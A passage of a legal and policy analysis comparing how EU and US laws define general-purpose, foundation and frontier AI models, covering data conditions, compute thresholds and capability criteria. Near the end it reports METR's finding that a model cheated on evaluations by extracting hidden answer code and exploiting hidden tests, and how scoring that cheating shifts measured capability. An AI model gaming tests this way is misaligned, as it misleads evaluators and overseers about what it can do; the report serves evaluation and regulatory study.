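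The guidelines give no example of a model that fails the criterion but is still general enough to count as a general-purpose model. The April draft included one, a speech model that performed about as well as text models on a similar range of tasks, but the final criterion covers speech directly. If a model has broad abilities but produces no language, images or video, perhaps because it controls robots, its developer can rely on the general exception but has no example to compare it with.

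### What "significant generality" and "competently" leave undecided

Legislators did not specify how many tasks make a wide range, or how different two tasks must be to count as distinct. Translation between fifty languages could be one task or many. Programming is harder to classify. In April 2025 the AI Office suggested that a model trained only on code might not be general-purpose, because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines omit that example and count code as text. Because a program can do almost anything a computer can do, a model that writes and runs code may be able to analyse company accounts or attack a network, even if its training data looked specialised.

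"Competently" has no stated standard either. It could mean as well as a professional, as well as an ordinary person, or well enough for somebody to use the result. The Commission comes closest to a standard in its example about sound effects. The model in that example can generate speech, but the speech does not stay consistent over a brief conversation, and the Commission does not count this as an additional competence. The example sets a very low minimum but does not settle whether a higher standard applies.

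It is also unclear at what stage to judge a model. A base model may do badly at tasks it handles well after a little post-training. "Capable of" could refer to what the model can do as supplied or to what a customer could easily get from it.

It is also not obvious what "significant generality" adds to "a wide range of distinct tasks", and the guidelines assess the two together. *General-purpose AI models*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), summarises the definition as covering models that people can deploy for various purposes. This is a good short explanation but does not help with a borderline case.

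Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, could eventually be used to measure whether a model is general enough to meet the definition. The AI Office considered them too immature in April 2025, but the July guidelines leave open using them later. The vagueness of the definition hardly matters for the largest models, because nobody would seriously argue that GPT-6 Astra lacks generality. It does affect smaller and more specialised models, whose developers often have the least legal help.

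### Where the guidelines still assume pretraining

When applying the computation threshold to an ordinary general-purpose model, the European Commission counts all computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, whether the training is self-supervised or uses another method.

The Commission also uses pretraining to decide where one model ends and another begins. It treats a model's life as starting with "the large pre-training run", the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general abilities. Any later development by the same provider belongs to the same model. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, all of them would count as a single model under this rule. The rule would then treat some of the largest recent gains in ability as updates to an existing model, though OpenAI would still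 have to keep its documentation current and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the dangers.

In the April draft, a provider's own later training could create a distinct model if it used more than a third of the computation needed for classification. The Commission dropped that rule for the original provider and kept a one-third test for other companies that modify a model. The AI Office had warned in April that its focus on the large pretraining run was "especially likely to change".

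A model developed without such a run would still fall under Article 3(63) if it were general. But its developer would have trouble applying the guidelines, because they would give no starting point for the model's lifecycle.

### The exception for research

Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 97 describes a narrower exception, for models whose "sole purpose" is research and development, and adds that the duties apply if a company later markets the model. Under Article 3, placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, whether for payment or free of charge, for others to distribute or use in the course of a commercial activity.

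A company can therefore train and study a very capable model without the model meeting the definition. The position is less clear once the company uses the model in its own business. In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission also counts internal use as placing on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to decide on loans would probably be covered. An AI company that used an unreleased model to write the code for its next product would be a harder case. The company could call this research and development, while the Commission could reply that the model had become essential to the product.

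### The extra rules for models with systemic risk

Some general-purpose models also count as having systemic risk, which brings further duties. Under Article 51(1), a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

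This standard is not tied to any training method, and the European Commission expects it to rise as models improve. Officials ask whether a model is among the most advanced, a looser test than the literal wording, which would cover only the few models that equal the best.

Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP in total to train it, which is 100 times the threshold for being general-purpose. By the formula above, a model with 100 billion parameters passes 10^25 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Unlike the 10^23 figure, this threshold is binding because it is in the Act itself, although the Commission can change it.

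A provider can try to rebut the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that its model will pass it. It may learn this before training begins, because companies plan large runs in advance. With the notification, it can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while officials consider the case. Safety measures are not grounds for rebuttal, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as a reason to say that the risk is absent.

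A model can also reach the frontier with less computation. In principle, Article 51(1) covers it as soon as it has the required capabilities. But the Commission ties the duty to notify to the computation threshold (a related rule covers modified models), so officials would probably have to discover and designate such a model themselves.

The rules on what to count make this more likely. Providers must count the computation used to generate non-public training data, including outputs they later discard. They need not count the training of the larger "teacher" model in distillation, which confirms the gap Meyers and colleagues described. They can also leave out the training of separate reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The rules only partly resolve Caputo's concern about reasoning models. Reinforcement learning counts when it updates the model, but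 recital 111 limits the total to computation before deployment, so longer reasoning during use does not count.

### The position in 2026

The July 2025 text appears to be the current one. In August 2026, the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* still listed only one piece of Commission guidance on general-purpose models, dated 18 July 2025. Another firm's update, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates guidelines on the subject to both 28 April and 18 July 2026. These dates are probably mistakes, because the update describes the same 10^23 threshold and no other source supports either date.

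The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mayer Brown's list of the changes includes later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on AI that creates sexual images of people without their consent, but no change to the definition of a general-purpose model.

### Definitions in other jurisdictions

Few other jurisdictions have defined these models in binding law. Schwab and colleagues examined laws, official guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 in twenty "middle-power" jurisdictions, including the EU. They use the term for places that host no frontier developer but influence how people use and regulate AI.

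All of the twenty jurisdictions except Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had at least one definition of general-purpose AI or of a related class such as generative AI. Of 101 documents, 42 contained a definition, but only five of those were binding: the EU Act, a Korean law and its enforcement decree, an Australian online safety standard and a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts. Another fifteen binding texts imposed duties without defining the class. In fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions with a definition, whether it applies depends on a written description or on the type of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea also use a capability threshold and a power to designate models.

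Researchers compared 52 definitions against six features, such as large scale and use as a foundation for other systems. The most common feature, training on vast amounts of unlabelled data, appeared in 22 definitions. More than two thirds of the definitions did not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is the main requirement in Article 3(63). Eighteen included none of the six features because they defined generative AI only by what it produces.

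This working paper uses a hand-picked sample, and its six features come partly from the EU Act, which helps to explain why only the EU has them all. The paper records whether a definition mentions training on unlabelled data, not whether the definition requires it. The EU is counted as having this feature even though its definition gives self-supervision only as an example, so the count does not show how many of the 22 definitions would exclude a general model trained in another way.

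## Reading the US definitions of foundation and frontier models

Under the main US texts, a model is a "foundation model" only if its developer trained it on a broad data set. That condition now appears in California law, New York law and a bill before Congress. The US texts do not mention self-supervision, but they are stricter about training than the EU Act, which gives self-supervision only as an example.

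### The executive order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, placed reporting duties on developers of "dual-use foundation models". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis of how lawmakers can draft such terms, quotes the definition in full. It covered a model that:

- is trained on broad data;
- "generally uses self-supervision";
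- has tens of billions of parameters or more;
- has uses in many different contexts; and
- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so.

The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding weaknesses to exploit in powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

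The first two conditions closely follow the Stanford report of 2021, where "generally" described a whole class of models. The word becomes ambiguous in a legal definition, which an official has to apply to one model at a time. It could mean that the model must have learned mainly by self-supervision, or that self-supervision is usual but its absence does not rule a model out.

The ambiguity had little practical effect, because the order had a second definition for the reporting duties. Until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. For a general model, computation was the only test, so a developer that trained one entirely by reinforcement learning would still have had to report. The order's temporary rule was therefore more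 neutral about training methods than its main definition.

### California's shorter definition

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that relied on computation and cost. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces SB 53's definitions. A foundation model is an AI model that meets three conditions:

1. It is "trained on a broad data set".
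2. It is "designed for generality of output".
3. It is "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

Unlike the executive order's definition, SB 53's definition does not include self-supervision, the number of parameters or dangerous abilities. Similar dangers appear instead in the Act's definition of "catastrophic risk", which determines what a large developer must assess. This change is better for developers because they can work out whether the law covers a model before they know whether it is dangerous.

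The three conditions probably also come from a European text. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed defining a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". SB 53 matches this wording, even using "distinctive" where "distinct" would be normal. EU negotiators later replaced the Parliament's wording with Article 3(63), so if California's drafters did borrow from the Parliament, they used a version the EU had already abandoned.

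### How New York came to use the same words

New York's legislature first passed a RAISE Act with a different definition. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a model qualified if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or if it was distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. The definition did not mention a broad data set, a general design or adaptability.

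Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended Act as closely tracking California's law, with a few important differences.

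Despite those differences, New York and California define foundation model and frontier model in nearly the same way. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the first version and inserts California's three conditions almost word for word. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the two states now cover the same models.

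The new definition is an odd choice if Hochul wanted a more specific test for coverage, because a developer can add up operations and dollars but has to argue about whether a data set is broad. It is also narrower in two ways. It may exclude a general model trained without a broad data set, and it drops the separate rule for distillation. A student model that cost $6 million to distil from a frontier model would have met the first definition. Under the second, its own training must exceed 10^26 operations, which would cost far more than $6 million. But the amendment also widened the law, because a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is no longer exempt when its training costs less than $100 million.

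### Illinois and the federal bills

Illinois lawmakers passed a third frontier law, SB 315, in 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the California and New York laws, but was written while SB 315 still awaited the governor's signature. By September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) listed Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws. The Illinois definition is best taken from the enacted text, because similar laws can define their terms differently, as New York's two versions did.

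Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists "foundation model" and "frontier model" among the defined terms. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and put the safety rules for frontier models into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. This bill repeats the three conditions exactly and adds only that the model must be made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce, which ties the bill to Congress's constitutional powers.

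The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8094, is closer to the executive order. Representative Don Beyer introduced it in March 2026 to make companies publish information about their models' training data, testing and operation. Among other requirements, a foundation model must be trained on broad data, and it must be one that "generally uses self-supervision" and "generally contains at least 1,000,000,000 parameters".

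If a model meets the definition of a foundation model, H.R. 8094 covers its provider when the model also meets any one of four conditions: it performs well at tasks that pose a significant risk, has more than 10 million monthly users, has more than 10 million monthly downloads, or exceeds 10^26 operations. The first three conditions would cover many models that the computation threshold misses. But a model that fails the definition of a foundation model isn't covered, however dangerous or popular it is.

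| Text | Status in December 2026 | Conditions on data and training method | Conditions on breadth | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Broad data, "generally" self-supervision | Wide range of contexts | 10^26 as a temporary test for reporting |
| RAISE Act, first version | Repealed | None, apart from the alternative for distilled models | None | 10^26 and $100 million, or distillation costing over $5 million |
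| SB 53 | Enacted | Broad data set | General output, adaptable to many tasks | 10^26 |
| RAISE Act, amended | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | Broad data set | Same as SB 53 | 10^26 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Broad data set | Same as SB 53 | 10^26 |
| H.R. 8094 | Bill | Broad data, "generally" self-supervision | General output, plus many contexts, tasks or outputs | 10^26 as one of four alternatives |

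### What counts as a broad data set

None of the three texts with the common wording defines "data set" or "broad". A collection of web pages, books and computer code is plainly a broad data set. A varied collection of text written by another model probably is too, so distillation can satisfy this condition even though it may not reach the computation threshold.

Reinforcement learning from scratch is harder to classify. Suppose a company could start with an untrained network, let it attempt thousands of kinds of computer tasks and reward it for succeeding. No collection of examples would exist when training began, and the network would learn only from its own attempts.

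A regulator could say that the recorded attempts are data and, because they cover many tasks, form a broad data set. The company would reply that training on a data set ordinarily means using a collection that someone has already assembled. It could add that the Acts mention reinforcement learning separately, as something a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", which suggests lawmakers had a different first stage in mind.

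The regulator's reading fits the purpose of the laws better, since the danger would be the same. But the company's reading is closer to ordinary usage, and judges are often reluctant to read words broadly when a company faces a penalty. In New York the penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

"Broad" could refer to the number of subjects, the number of sources or the amount of data. A data set made up only of computer code might include programs for banking, medicine and physics. A model's developer could call that data set narrow because it contains one kind of material, while a regulator could call it broad because the programs serve several fields. According to the analysis of the executive order, features of a data set other than its size are usually harder to measure but can capture information that a simple count misses.

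That extra information does not justify the data condition, because the law can exclude specialised models without it. A weather model could in principle exceed 10^26 operations, but the other two conditions already exclude it, because its output is not general and nobody could easily adapt it to a wide range of tasks. The data condition makes a difference only when a model meets both of the others, and these laws are meant to cover such models. The drafters could have removed the condition, or made it an example as the EU did, without bringing in specialised models.

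H.R. 8094 has a better reason to mention broad data, since one of its main purposes is disclosure of training data. Its reference to self-supervision is harder to defend, because the public has the same interest in knowing where the data came from whatever training method the developer used.

### Who must have intended the generality

"Designed for generality of output" seems to refer to the developer's intention, since users do not design the model and the texts contain no test based on how they use it. Evidence of that intention could include planning documents, the choice of training tasks and what the company tells customers.

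Intention is an awkward test for models whose abilities often surprise their developers. A company might set out to build a programming assistant and find that it can also plan experiments and negotiate contracts. A strict reading of the condition would exclude that model because the company designed it for one job. A court could avoid this result by considering whether a model with that design would naturally produce general output. The EU definition avoids the problem because it depends on whether a model displays generality, whatever its developer intended.

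The timing is also unclear. A company that notices the wider abilities and trains the model further to improve them has arguably designed the later version for generality. A regulator would have a weaker case if the company only changed the advertising.

The word "output" causes another difficulty, because general output is different from general ability. A language model clearly has general output, since it can write about anything. A model that controls a robot might produce only motor instructions, yet those instructions could let the robot cook, repair machinery or assemble a weapon. The model's developer could say that the output is always the same kind of signal. A regulator would have to describe the output by its effects, which is reasonable but not the most natural reading of the words.

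### What "adaptable" adds

The third condition concerns what someone could make a model do, which helps to cover base models that have not yet had post-training. It also sets a lower standard than the EU's "capable of competently performing", because the US wording sets no requirement for how well the adapted model works.

The condition also does not say who does the adapting or how much effort they may spend. With enough new training, a developer could turn almost any large network into something else. If that counted as adaptation, the condition would exclude very little. A more sensible reading is that adaptation must take much less work than building a new model, but the texts do not state that limit, so courts and regulators would have to supply it.

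A developer could argue that a finished product is not covered because it already performs many tasks without adaptation. This argument is weak, since a user who gives a model new instructions is adapting it in an ordinary sense. H.R. 8094 removes the doubt by offering alternatives. A model is broad enough if it applies across many contexts, if people can adapt it to many tasks, or if it can produce a wide range of outputs. Of these texts, the bill has the breadth test that is easiest to meet, although its wording on training is the strictest.

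### Counting the training that comes later

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all count more than pretraining towards the threshold. The total includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant modification that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model".

This matters for reasoning models. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning:

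7 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

Pretraining alone would leave the model below the threshold, but the total puts it above. The developer could not avoid the law by moving computation from pretraining to the second stage. As in the EU, the computation a model uses to answer questions does not count.

But the clause fixes how compute is counted and leaves the definition of a foundation model unchanged. Reinforcement learning counts toward the total when a developer applies it to an existing foundation model. A network trained by reinforcement learning alone would have no preceding foundation model, although a regulator could call the whole process its "original training run". Even if the regulator won that argument, the model would still have to meet the condition on broad data.

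Problems also arise when two companies contribute to a model's training. For example, Company A might train an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and Company B might add 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. If the original run counts towards the total regardless of who carried it out, the new model is a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company used that much. On this reading, the new model would be a frontier model under the Act, but neither company would have any duties.

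The federal bill changes one word in the clause, which may cause problems. California and New York count "other material modifications", a phrase they leave undefined. The FRONTIER Act counts any "other substantial modification", but elsewhere defines that term as a significant change in how a company *deploys* a frontier model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, neither of which necessarily uses any training computation. A new kind of post-training that was neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning would therefore fit California's wording much more easily than the federal bill's. The bill's July text also refers several times to "subsection (l)" of a section that numbers its definitions, apparently meaning number 12.

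### Assumptions outside the definition

Repairing the definition of a foundation model would still leave assumptions about technology elsewhere in these texts. The most important ones concern model weights. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training" and helps turn inputs into outputs. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same definition.

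Several duties depend on this term. Large developers must explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. Unauthorised access to the weights can also be a "critical safety incident", which developers must report. The deadline is 72 hours under the New York Act and the federal bill. In California and New York, unauthorised access counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, while under the federal bill the access alone would be enough.

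These rules suit a model whose abilities are nearly all in its weights, because someone who steals the weights can run the model. They suit an agent less well, because a thief who already had access to the underlying model might gain a lot by copying the agent's notes, tools and detailed instructions without touching the weights. The gap in incident reporting is limited, however, because all three texts' lists of critical safety incidents also include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control and certain kinds of deception by the model, none of which depends on weights.

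Another part of the FRONTIER Act handles the same problem better. It would let the Secretary of Commerce order the suspension or restriction of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would also apply to versions made by changing the model's "weights or parameters". The order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the original's "outputs, weights, or internal representations". This includes distillation, which the main definition does not address, so a company could not escape the order by training another model on the restricted model's answers.

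The definition of catastrophic risk also depends, less obviously, on the term "foundation model". All three texts exclude risks from information that is already publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This exclusion is sensible, since a model that repeats a library book adds little danger. But suppose a powerful model fell outside the definition of a foundation model because it had no broad data set, and it made instructions for a weapon publicly available. That model would be "a source other than a foundation model", so a covered developer could argue that the same instructions from its own model no longer counted as a catastrophic risk. The gap in the definition would therefore also weaken the duties on models that the law does cover.

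Some assumptions do little harm. New York requires a developer's public report to list "the languages supported by the frontier model", as though every such model used language. The federal bill adds "if any", which is enough to accommodate a model that controls machines.

### One wording and one shared gap

With uniform definitions, a developer can decide once whether a model is covered, and a ruling in one state can guide lawyers and judges in another. At a Washington panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, warned that states could adopt different definitions of AI products. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers thought inconsistent rules would be especially costly for smaller businesses. That argument is weaker for frontier models than in most areas of AI law, because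 few small businesses train models with more than 10^26 operations.

Uniformity gives every law using this wording the same weak point. If a court held that a model trained by reinforcement learning had no broad data set, developers would cite the ruling in other states, and each legislature might have to amend its own Act. New York's first definition would have been a useful backup, since it did not depend on the kind of data. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative on the same panel, defended the states as "laboratories of democracy", but New York dropped its alternative definition before it could be tested.

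For now the benefit outweighs the drawback, because no developer can make a frontier language model without pretraining. That could change faster than legislatures can act. The federal bill would let an official raise the numerical thresholds but not rewrite the three conditions. It would be best to keep the common text and correct it everywhere it appears, starting with the condition on data.

Federal preemption, which stops states from making their own rules on a subject, could make the gap harder to close. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The bill matches the scope of preemption to the functions it would take over, according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

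The match is incomplete for models outside the definition. The parts on transparency and audits refer to "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines only in relation to frontier models, so a state could argue that it could still regulate other models in these areas. The part on incident reporting refers to safety or security incidents involving "an AI model" and has no such limit in its text, although its heading mentions frontier AI. Read literally, it would stop a state from requiring reports of incidents involving a powerful model that the federal definition had missed, even though the federal duty would not apply to that model either.

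### Where the federal bill stands

The FRONTIER Act was still a bill at the start of December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a September record of the bill's progress, lists six sponsors from both parties. It shows that the House received the bill on 23 July and referred it to two committees the same day, with no later action. According to Saxena, Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and thought the separate AI bills could be combined in time for a December vote.

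On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version of the bill that would turn the preemption clause into a floor, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. State laws with stronger protections would survive, which could let a state cover models that the federal definition misses. But Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so any changes to the definitions were unknown.

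*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may advance the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Unless the current Congress passes the bill before then, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

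## Choosing the criterion: inputs, capabilities, risk or novelty

If legislators dropped the broad-data condition from the US definitions, training computation would decide almost every case. They could also choose a different criterion. In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, compares definitions based on the technical inputs to a model, its measured capabilities, the risk it poses, and how little regulators yet know about it.

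| Criterion | What somebody measures | When the answer is available | Who can find it | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical inputs | Computation, number of parameters, size or type of data set | Before training, as a forecast | The developer, and a regulator that can see its records | Efficient models stay below the threshold |
| Capabilities | Performance on tests | After training | The developer or an outside evaluator | The score depends on how the evaluator runs the test |
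| Risk | Likely harm, given the users and the safeguards | After testing, and it changes after release | No one yet has an agreed method | Key terms stay undefined |
| Novelty | How far a model differs from those that regulators have studied | Once a regulator has compared it with known models | The regulator | Dangerous models leave the class once they are familiar |

The institute treats computation as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. A criterion closer to risk better reflects what legislators care about, but it is harder to measure and the result comes later.

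### Technical inputs

Computation is the most popular input because it tracks performance more closely than data set size or parameter count, and developers find it harder to manipulate. It is also the most neutral of the three, because all training on digital computers uses operations, whatever the method. A rule about data set size assumes that the developer starts with a data set, and a rule about parameter count assumes a model made of adjustable numbers.

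Inputs that describe a technique cause more trouble. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how EU law on genetically modified organisms targeted crops altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may produce crops that are just as risky or riskier. AI developers could similarly avoid a rule conditioned on broad data or self-supervision by changing how they train their models.

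But counting training operations is a poor way to judge what a model can do. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation), sees no strong technical basis for the 10^26 threshold, which no model on the market had passed when President Biden's order adopted it. Besides distilling a large model, developers can shrink it by storing its weights less precisely (quantization) or removing some of them (pruning), while keeping much of its ability.

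The mismatch is worst when somebody modifies an existing model. *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis of a California bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, compared the data used to train GPT-4 with the data needed to change a model's behaviour. According to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or 65 million times less data. Yet under the bill, responsibility passed to the company doing the fine-tuning only after it had used 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the bill's threshold for a new model.

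### Two versions of SB 1047

SB 1047, later vetoed, is a good text for comparing criteria because its drafters changed them halfway through. Its duties applied to developers of "covered models". The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model that met either of two conditions:

1. The developer trained it with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
2. The developer used enough computing power that the model "could reasonably be expected" to perform at least as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks.

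The final version kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for newly trained models but replaced the second condition with a requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million. The developer would calculate that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, regardless of any private discount.

At first the price changed nothing. A cost of $100 million for 10^26 operations is one dollar per 10^18 operations, and in 2024 computing was more expensive than that, so every model above the first threshold was also above the second. As computing gets cheaper, the cost condition takes over. If *p* is the price of one operation, a model is covered only above this number of operations:

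threshold = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ *p*)

At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, so the effective threshold doubles. Three hypothetical models trained at that price show the difference between the versions, assuming the 10^26 figure still applied.

| Model | Operations | Cost | Performance | 10^26 alone | May 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
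| A, cheap but capable | 4 × 10^25 | $20 million | Matches the 2024 standard | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| B, also cheap but capable | 1.2 × 10^26 | $60 million | Exceeds the 2024 standard | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| C, costly but weak | 3 × 10^26 | $150 million | Below the 2024 standard | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The May version added Model A because "or" let a model qualify by meeting either condition. The final version removed Model B because "and" required a model to meet both. Model C is covered throughout. Its developer spent a lot on it and the result was disappointing, but neither version set a minimum level of ability that would have excluded it.

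The Assembly committee had foreseen that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a catastrophe, and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless, with paperwork that would overwhelm the regulator. The cost condition addressed only the second problem, and it excluded cheaper models without checking that they were harmless. The committee noted that if those models turned out to be dangerous, only the legislature could change the $100 million figure.

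The May version's capability alternative also had flaws. It compared a developer's model with one that did not exist. According to the committee, 10^26 operations was then roughly ten times what any existing model had taken, so a developer would have had to guess a hypothetical competitor's benchmark scores. The wording also tied expected performance to the "quantity of computing power", so a developer whose model did well because of unusually good data could have argued that nobody would have expected such performance from so little computing.

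The reference to 2024 also fixed the standard in time, so each year more small models reach it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analysis records an earlier wording, "similar performance capabilities", which had no date. That standard would probably have risen as developers learned to get more out of 10^26 operations. The EU's standard of high-impact capabilities moves with the most advanced models. A fixed standard makes sense for a danger such as help with making a weapon, which does not shrink because better models exist, but a moving one makes more sense if the worry is about abilities that nobody has seen before.

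### What a capability score depends on

A capability criterion does not depend on how a developer trained the model, so it would hold up better than any list of inputs if training methods changed. But someone has to measure the capability, and Wang and colleagues explain why this is harder for general models than for a system with one task, such as predicting loan defaults. The loan system has a known range of inputs and past cases with known outcomes, so two evaluators can run the same test and get the same answer. A general model has no single task to test, and small changes in how people prompt or adapt it can change the result.

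Two measurements from 2026 show how much this matters. The first comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a measure based on the length of tasks. Evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert, let the model attempt it, and fit a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is:

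chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *k* controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. It also included exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon using three ways of scoring these attempts. Suppose a law covered every model with a horizon above 24 hours.

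| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Covered by the imaginary law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given | Yes |

Writing one scoring method into the law would not settle the matter, because both confidence intervals include 24 hours. Even after METR (2026) added long tasks in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

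The right scoring method depends on what the law is for. If legislators worry about cyberattacks, a model that breaks into the hidden test code has shown a relevant skill, and scoring the attempt as a failure hides it. If they want to know whether a model can carry out long research projects, the exploit proves little. METR's usual method would also create a bad incentive if a law adopted it, because a model that cheated often would get a shorter time horizon and might escape regulation.

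METR still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and would not enable fully automated AI research. Expert judgement therefore held up better than the number, which supports letting a regulator weigh several kinds of evidence. The case gives less support to relying on voluntary arrangements, because OpenAI's lawyers had to approve METR's post before publication, and METR itself warns the public against treating the exercise as formal oversight.

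The other measurement, which involves no cheating, uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzles that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects the model to the puzzles. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, as OpenAI's own tools do.

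Astra's score depends on both the harness and the amount of reasoning that the evaluator allows. On the Standard harness it scored 17.5% at the "low" setting and 62.7% at the maximum, while on the other harness it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. A hypothetical legal threshold of 80% would fall between the two harnesses' scores. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the one that scored 62.7%.

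In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, and in September OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra cited the 99.9% score. A company that is selling a model prefers the higher score, but it would have a reason to prefer the lower one if 80% were a legal threshold.

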